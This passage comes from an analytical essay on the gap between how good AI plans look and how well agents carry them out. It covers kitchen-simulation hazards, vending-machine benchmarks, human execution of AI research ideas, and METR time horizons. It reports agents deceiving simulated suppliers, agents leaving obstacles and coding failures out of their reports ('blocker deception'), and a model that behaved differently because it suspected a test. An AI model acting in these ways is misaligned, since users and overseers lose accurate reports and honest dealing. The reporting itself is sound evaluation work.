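Seeing the result of each step almost eliminated immediate failures, because the simulator reported them and the agent could try something else. But latent failures nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions an agent takes while recovering give it more chances to contaminate something. The agent may also carry out more of its plan, since an agent that fails to pick up the chicken can't spread its bacteria.

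In the horizon formula, c is the share of damaging errors corrected in time. Feedback raised c to almost 1 for errors that blocked an action, but did not raise it for errors that the kitchen didn't report. An agent tested only on tasks that report every error could therefore seem much better at recovering than it would be on other tasks.

Predicting effects in advance worked best, and a further experiment suggests why. When GPT-5.4 was prompted only to track objects' locations and states, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it was prompted only to check for hazards, latent failures fell by half and immediate failures hardly changed. GPT-5.4 can evidently recognize that raw chicken contaminates a board, but its plans often didn't account for such hazards until the prompt included a hazard check, and a prompt can only cover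 the kinds of hazards that somebody has thought of.

### Running a business for months

Small failures have more time to add up when an agent runs a business. The plan for running a vending machine is simple: buy goods cheaply, restock before the machine is empty, and charge more than the goods cost. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, February 2025) tested whether models could keep following this plan in a simulation. Each task was simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens.

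Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some then went into what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops, in which they pursued something irrelevant and rarely returned to the business. The failures showed no clear connection with when the context window filled up.

A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent and deliveries that arrive late or not at all. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five or six runs.

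| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

These results from September 2026 show that recent models can keep a simple business going for a year, though a newer model isn't always better at it. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but the difference may be chance, since it is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average.

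Part of the money came from deceiving suppliers, which a one-sentence plan wouldn't include. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 invented past prices to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that it had received some shipments twice.

Claude Fable 5.2, a newer and generally stronger model, came only twelfth. According to Andon Labs' account, reported by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model suspected that it was being tested and even recalled details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers. Each cautious decision could look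 prudent on its own, but over a year the caution cost the business a great deal. The low rank may also reflect how this model behaves in tests more than how it would run a real shop.

Real businesses have done worse than the simulated ones. In Project Vend, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs, a language model ran a small shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could research suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop lost money in the first phase because the model's mistakes accumulated and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase went better, but the shop had gained a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped.

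Customers are harder to simulate than late deliveries. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another vending machine, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. The San Francisco store was losing money in September 2026 and had few customers. More encouragingly, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a café in Stockholm as a success after an agent had run it for two weeks. But a new café may draw curious customers at first, and two weeks is too short for slow mistakes to show.

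The latest models had even less time in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they invented real businesses and ran them without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Some ideas sound plausible, such as printing funeral programs at a day's notice, but that business made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, largely because it spent so little.

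Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours either, and nobody scored the business plans beforehand, so the losses don't show whether the agents had bad ideas or carried out good ones badly. The ranking also shows that a measure of results can mislead, because an agent that does almost nothing will rank above one that tries and fails.

### Obstacles the agent leaves out of its report

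An agent may also run into an obstacle and finish its work without telling the user. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compared the two new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

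OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already included tests for deception about coding work and for how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026) repeats a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. A doubled rate can still be low, so users can't tell from that figure alone how often to expect the problem.

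Although the word "deception" suggests an intention to mislead, the effect on the user is the same if the model just leaves the obstacle out. Suppose the plan says to check the new figures against last year's file, and the file is missing. If the agent skips the check and reports that the work is complete, the user has a sound plan and a reassuring report, but can't tell from either that the check never happened. The user also loses the chance to supply the file, which might have been the easiest fix.

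OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The models could therefore often report an obstacle when instructed to, much as GPT-5.4 could avoid contaminating the salad when prompted to check for hazards. Owen advises programmers to run the tests themselves and read the changes before accepting them.

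## AI research ideas carried out by people

An agent can ruin a good plan by clicking the wrong button, so its failures are poor evidence about the plan. Having skilled people carry out AI-written plans removes much of that problem, because a plan that fails when a capable person follows it faithfully was probably unsound. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas this way, and the AI ideas turned out much worse than reviewers had expected.

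The ideas came from an earlier study by the same group, in which 49 language-processing researchers and an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, separately wrote proposals for new projects. Each proposal described a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve their math, and experiments to test it. A panel of 79 researchers scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI ideas as more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

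For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. The AI had written 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. The researchers named their preferred topics, and each was then assigned an idea at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, judged the papers and the code. Each project got four or five reviews.

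### Scores before and after the work

The table gives average scores out of 10. The last two columns give the correlation between an idea's early and final scores, which Si and colleagues report in an appendix.

| Criterion | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.019 | −0.084 |
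| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.321 | +0.205 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | +0.172 | +0.022 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.092 | +0.158 |

The effectiveness score was a forecast before the work and afterwards a measure of how well the method had done in the experiments. A 3 meant about as good as existing methods, and a 5 meant mixed results. On average, the forecasts for human ideas were almost exactly right, while those for AI ideas were nearly two points too high.

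After people carried out the ideas, scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but not significantly so when each idea counted once. When each of the 181 reviews counted separately, the difference was significant for every criterion except novelty. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent, because if an experiment fails, all of its reviewers see the same failure. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that these ideas ended up worse than the human ones.

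The eight correlations average almost exactly zero. With so few projects, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.40 for AI ideas, or ±0.46 for human ones, to be unlikely to arise by chance. The −0.321 for excitement may therefore be due to chance, and the study can't rule out a moderate positive relationship for effectiveness. Still, the results resemble the near-zero correlations that Oota and colleagues found for household plans. Even for human ideas, where the average forecast was right, the reviewers showed little ability to tell which ideas would work.

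### What reviewers saw only after the work

Many reviewers who read the ideas before the experiments were run assumed the method would succeed. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the project would make a solid paper if the experiments went well. After the experiments, almost all of the reviewers discussed the results. For instance, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

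In the finished papers, the reviewers also noticed flaws that they could have found in the proposals but rarely did, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements. Some of these complaints concern the executor's work as well as the idea, but the reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups and judged that both had followed the original ideas about equally well.

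The executors made an average of 3.1 changes per project for AI ideas and 2.9 for human ones. Some changes repaired plans that nobody could have carried out as written. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another called for a technique that needs access to a model's inner workings, which the chosen models didn't allow. As with the invalid block plan, a person can notice such a problem and work around it.

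Replacing human judges with automatic scoring may have hurt the AI ideas. Six of them called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, but the executors switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, an early reviewer had praised the human judging as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticized its absence. None of the human ideas was changed in this way. But when Si and colleagues left out the six projects, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

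### Other explanations for the drop

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the fall in the AI ideas' average score, even though they started higher and fell further. It occurs when someone selects cases for their extreme scores. Part of an extreme score is usually luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. The researchers grouped the ideas by author and drew them at random rather than by score. Luck in the ratings of single ideas should also mostly cancel out over 24 of them. Regression to the mean probably does explain why some highly rated ideas fell a long way.

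The two sets of reviewers may also have had different standards. But stricter reviewers would have lowered the scores of both AI and human ideas, and the scores of human ideas barely changed on three of the four criteria. The people who carried out the AI ideas also differed slightly from those who carried out the human ideas. They spent less time on average, 94 hours against 113, but were more familiar with their topics.

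A bigger weakness is that only 43 of the 66 people who started finished their projects. One stopped because the idea was too vague, and the rest gave personal reasons. If some of them actually stopped because their idea was going badly, the final scores leave out those ideas, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) say in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that the experts wrote the human ideas on the spot, so the ideas may not have been the experts' best. Weaker human ideas would make the comparison easier for the AI, so they can't explain why the AI ideas fell further. The hardest question to settle is how far the result extends beyond one 2024 model and one kind of research. The researchers chose prompting methods because testing them takes few resources, but a plan for a large laboratory project could fail for different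 reasons.

### Predicting results from the idea alone

A model trained on past results might predict which ideas will succeed better than early scores do. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from published papers and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it chose correctly 77% of the time.

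On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the majority vote of five human experts was right 22 times (48.9%), no better than chance, while the trained system was right 29 times (64.4%). With so few pairs, luck could account for some of the system's lead. The experts often favored ideas with complicated mathematics even when those ideas had done worse.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas with unpublished results from the experiment by Si and colleagues. They used 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with the existing method it was supposed to beat. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always choosing the existing method might also do well if most of the new ideas failed. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that a model can forecast what the reviewers could not.

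*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model, which was right on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. An answer counted only if the model chose the correct idea with the pair in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. On research outside language processing, the small model fell to 45.7%, about level with GPT-5. A version trained to explain its choices often gave poor reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date, so a correct forecast can come with an explanation that doesn't help in judging the plan.

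More recent models can forecast some results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose changes to programs for eight data-science tasks and then ran the changes. Five models tried to predict each change's effect. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 changes. Its predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the actual effects, but it underestimated the large ones.

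A correlation of 0.7 is far higher than any in the human-execution study, but the task was also easier. The models received the existing program, its score and usually the exact code change, and the three strongest did worse when they had only the idea. The researchers had also asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, which created a wider spread of outcomes than if every idea had been meant to improve it.

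*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes systems that use such forecasts to choose which experiments to run or to reward a model during training. A model rewarded this way could learn to write ideas that appeal to the forecaster whether or not they work. Polished writing can already mislead a judge. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the pairs, and letting it look up related papers did not prevent this.

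### When software carries out the ideas

Researchers can't spend a hundred hours on every idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which models write ideas and turn them into code, and a cluster of computers runs the experiments. They used it on two problems: improving a method for training a small model to do math, and speeding up the early training of another small model.

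Most of the ideas ran, but the success rate depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On the math problem, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Claude wrote the code itself, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. The choice of model mattered much less in a later test by Bansal and colleagues, where two models carried out the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same result for 58 of them. The tasks in that test were smaller, and ideas that specified exact settings left the model little to decide.

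The automated system's typical idea did not improve on the existing method. On the math problem, the existing method reached 48.0% accuracy, while ideas that changed the training algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model. But the best of these ideas reached 67.4%, and an idea that only tuned the existing settings reached 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students in a Stanford course (68.8%). On the other problem, the system cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

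Most of these ideas deserved low marks, but the system still worked because it ran hundreds of them, kept those that beat the existing method, and generated new variants of those. When ideas are easy to try and their results are easy to measure, the quality of the best idea matters much more than the average quality.

When the researchers trained a Qwen3 model using the results as a reward, its average result improved but its best did not. By the end, 119 of every 128 ideas for the second problem were one of two simple changes that reliably ran.

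### Evidence from 2026 models

No one seems to have repeated the human-execution experiment with 2026 models. The closest test is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which also uses the same executor for AI and human plans. A model or a human expert designs experiments for one of eight machine-learning problems, and a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries them out. The coding agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each problem, and their best attempt on each problem became the standard.

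Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. The best expert attempt needed, on average, 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both the design and the coding as when it designed and directed another copy of itself to code.

This result is strong evidence that a current model can design useful experiments, but it involves a different skill from the one Si, Hashimoto and Yang measured. The model sees each result before it proposes the next experiment, so it can drop a poor first idea after losing some time. It also starts with a well-defined problem and a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the advantage of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Nobody scored the first plans separately,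 so the test can't show whether readers would still overrate them.

Other studies suggest that AI ideas still have a recognizable style. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind published papers and asked them for new ideas. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), 78.4% of AI ideas combined elements of the papers the system had read.

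Such combinations may look novel to a reviewer but add little in practice, which would fit the drop after execution. Still, combining known parts is not a bad method in itself. In TasteVal, 72% of the human experts' final submissions combined published components, and combinations were also the most common type among the models' better runs.

Experts may also have become harder to impress. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers compared AI proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing which were from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Reviewers in the earlier study had expected AI ideas to work better than human ones. The human ideas were stronger this time, since researchers had already tested them and dropped what didn't work. Several of the AI models were small, and nobody carried out the AI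 proposals.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers produced entirely by AI with 41 from two leading journals, and attributed 71% of the difference in quality to the ideas and 29% to the execution. Language models did all of the grading. Those that graded the ideas were trained on past publication decisions to recognize what prestigious journals accept, and every human paper in the sample came from such a journal. This probably inflates the share attributed to ideas, so the 71% is weaker evidence than the experiment in which people carried out the ideas.

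## How planning scores and completed work have changed across model generations

Much of the evidence that AI plans look better than their results comes from models of 2024 and 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Scores on formal planning tests rose sharply in late 2024 and 2025, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Agents' success at completing work rose later. The best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of a set of freelance projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026. Whether the gap has closed depends on which planning test and which kind of work one compares.

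### Planning scores since GPT-4

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on PlanBench. The model scored 97.8% in Blocksworld, up from GPT-4's 34.3%, and 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld, up from 4.3%. But it solved only about 24% of larger Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. Gemini-3-flash later reached about 97% across four PlanBench domains, though GPT-5.4 did far worse.

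Scores on NATURAL PLAN's trip-planning tasks rose similarly, from 31.1% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 98.4% for Gemini-3-flash, although the dispute over how to count travel days makes the low scores hard to interpret. Progress since GPT-4-Turbo's 4.4% on TravelPlanner is harder to track because newer travel tests, such as Trip+ and TREK, use different rules.

Comparisons with classical planners cover a wider range of difficulty. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models dating from June 2024 to February 2025 on 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, each solved 63.4%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. Thinking mode raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 58.1% to 63.4% and Gemini 2 Flash's from 23.7% to 35.5%. The two leading models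 failed in different ways, since 73.4% of o1's planned actions could run, compared with 51.1% of Claude's.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* tested models on much harder problems than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The paper's Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The researchers generated 360 problems in eight domains to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training, and checked every plan with VAL. Each model got the same instructions and no tools. A second version of the test replaced all the names with random strings, which is harsher than the misleading names in Mystery Blocksworld.

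| Model or program | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 came out three months after DeepSeek-R1 but solved only an eighth as many problems. Unlike GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason at length before it answers, which probably explains more of the difference than release date does.

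Newer models also rely less on familiar names. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer problems when the names were meaningless, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognized, it solved seven fewer problems in total.

The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 in a domain about making sandwiches and lost 16 to 31 in one about planetary rovers. The classical planner ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed far more computing power.

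Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% overall, and o1 scored 63.4% on the older competition problems. Gemini's problems were much harder, so the small difference in percentages doesn't reflect most of the progress. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored lower on Armony and colleagues' test, where 54% of its plans were valid.

### How researchers measure completed work

METR's time horizon converts an agent's success rate into human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

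1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

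The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve reaches 0.8. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

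GPT-4's 50% horizon was about five minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. According to METR (2026), it doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025.

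The longest time-horizon estimates are the least certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

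*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the growth just after GPT-4 was within this easier range, but the growth since GPT-5 was not.

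The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. An agent passes a project if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

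OSWorld gives an agent a working desktop computer and a task, such as changing a spreadsheet, and a script checks the result. When the test appeared in 2024, the best agent finished 12.2% of the tasks and people finished 72.4%. By September 2025, Anthropic had reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the successor, OSWorld 2.0, so its score is not comparable to the human rate on the original test.

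OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the internal research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

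### The two series side by side

The table groups the scores by model generation. Where the table lists no model, the score is for the best agent tested or, for OpenAI's research tasks, for whichever agents its staff were using. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Generation | Planning scores | METR horizon at 50% / 80% | Other completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024: GPT-4 | PlanBench Blocksworld 34.3%; NATURAL PLAN trips 31.1%; TravelPlanner 4.4% (GPT-4-Turbo) | About 5 min / – | OSWorld 12.2% |
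| Late 2024 to mid-2025: first reasoning models | PlanBench Blocksworld 97.8% (o1-preview); older competition problems 63.4% (o1) | 1 h 32 min / 20 min (o3) | – |
| Late 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 | Harder competition problems 57% (GPT-5), 65% (Gemini 3 Pro); four PlanBench domains about 97% (Gemini-3-flash) | 2 h 17 min / 25 min (GPT-5) | OSWorld 61.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5); Remote Labor Index 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Harder competition problems 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | About 12 h / about 1 h (Claude Opus 4.6) | OpenAI research tasks 23% |
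| Late 2026 | Armony and colleagues' problems 54% (Claude Opus 4.8) | About a work week / – (GPT-6 Astra) | OSWorld 2.0 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra); Remote Labor Index 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2); OpenAI research tasks 46% |

The gap between planning scores and completed-work scores depends heavily on which benchmarks are compared. In GPT-4's generation, the Blocksworld score was 22 percentage points above the OSWorld score. The later PlanBench score of about 97% is 24 points above the OSWorld 2.0 score. The score on harder competition planning problems was 54 points above the Remote Labor Index score in late 2025 and 27 points above it in 2026. However, the OSWorld 2.0 score is about 5 points higher than the score on those same planning problems. These tests have no tasks in common, so none of the differences measures how much is lost between a plan and its execution.

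Changes within a single test are easier to interpret. Percentages move slowly near 0 and 100, so it helps to compare the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the 360 planning problems, the odds rose about 22-fold from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which came out four months later, and then only 1.6-fold from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Remote Labor Index, they rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. The large gain in formal planning therefore came before the large gain in freelance work. If the two kinds of ability are related, GPT-5's generation could already plan far better than its predecessors while agents still failed at nearly every real project.

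The gap has also moved to longer tasks. Models of GPT-4's generation failed half of the tasks that took a person about five minutes, and GPT-6 Astra fails half of those that take a person about a week. Agents also complete more tasks of a given length. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Nobody published scores for the agents' plans, so it is unknown whether planning or execution improved more on those tasks.

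Task length only partly predicts whether an agent will succeed. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours of human work, but OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Part of the difference may come from how each organization estimated human time, or from which models OpenAI's staff were using. The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained, have clear instructions and can mostly be scored by a program, whereas research tasks inside a company depend on earlier decisions and code that a newcomer wouldn't know. In METR's follow-up work, agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

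The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is a kind of planning. A model can therefore rival the best classical planners when it is given every rule, yet still write poor plans when it must also decide what is worth doing.

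### Why the measure changes the answer

When models score near the maximum on a planning test, the gap between their planning and task completion scores will shrink even if planning and execution improve equally. A model that scores 97% on planning can gain at most 3 more points, however much its planning improves, while an agent that completes 41% of its tasks can gain up to 59.

Harder tests have the opposite effect. Scores fell when OSWorld 2.0 replaced OSWorld, and when researchers moved from problems with 5 blocks to problems with 477. Test makers also tend to discard tasks that models already pass. Scores tracked across old and new tests can therefore stay flat for years while the models improve.

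Changes in OpenAI's tasks are harder to see because its researchers choose what to give the agents. They may assign harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would lower the success rate, but they may also learn which tasks suit an agent, which would raise it. OpenAI wrote in its September report that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If so, the doubled success rate may understate the improvement, since limiting the comparison to tasks of two to four hours doesn't hold difficulty constant.

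Agent software improves along with the models. METR tries different software with each new model, including products such as Claude Code and Codex, and chooses what suits the model before the main test. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting horizon reflects both the model and its software. Han's web agent rose from 31 to 57 points with the same model, which shows how much software alone might contribute. The tests against classical planners allow no tools, so better software can't raise those scores. Some of the recent catching up may therefore come from better tools and error handling rather than better models.

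Measured progress also depends on the pass mark, because an agent can go from meeting a third of the marking criteria to meeting two-thirds without finishing any more work that its employer would accept. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the marking criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

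### Separating ability from reliability

An agent that can do a task may not do it every time. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons seems to measure this inconsistency. All the figures below are METR's estimates. The LessWrong user tdko relayed those for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
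| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would always be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1. Every model in the table has a higher ratio, and the ratio has grown. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon became more than six times as long, while the 80% horizon became two and a half times as long. On these figures, the length of tasks that models can sometimes complete has grown much faster than the length they can complete dependably.

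The trend is weaker than it looks, though. Under METR's curve, the ratio equals 4^(1/b), so it depends only on the curve's steepness, and a few odd failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve. The last row comes from a newer set of tasks than the others, and METR corrected a mistake in its calculations soon after publishing that row. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar and expects similar trends at higher reliability levels.

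An agent can also have a low 80% horizon without being erratic. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, then over four attempts at each task it would succeed at least once on about 65% of the tasks and all four times on about 35%. For an agent with a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, those figures would be 94% and 6%. Both agents have the same average success rate, but the second succeeds only some of the time on many more tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon is therefore short in large part because there are tasks it can't do at all.

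Repeating the same task shows the difference more directly. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al.) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given several chances, they got at least one answer right in every group, which suggests that they had the necessary ability. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

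Some of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The drop still matters for agents on long tasks, because at 97% per step, an agent has only about a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without an error.

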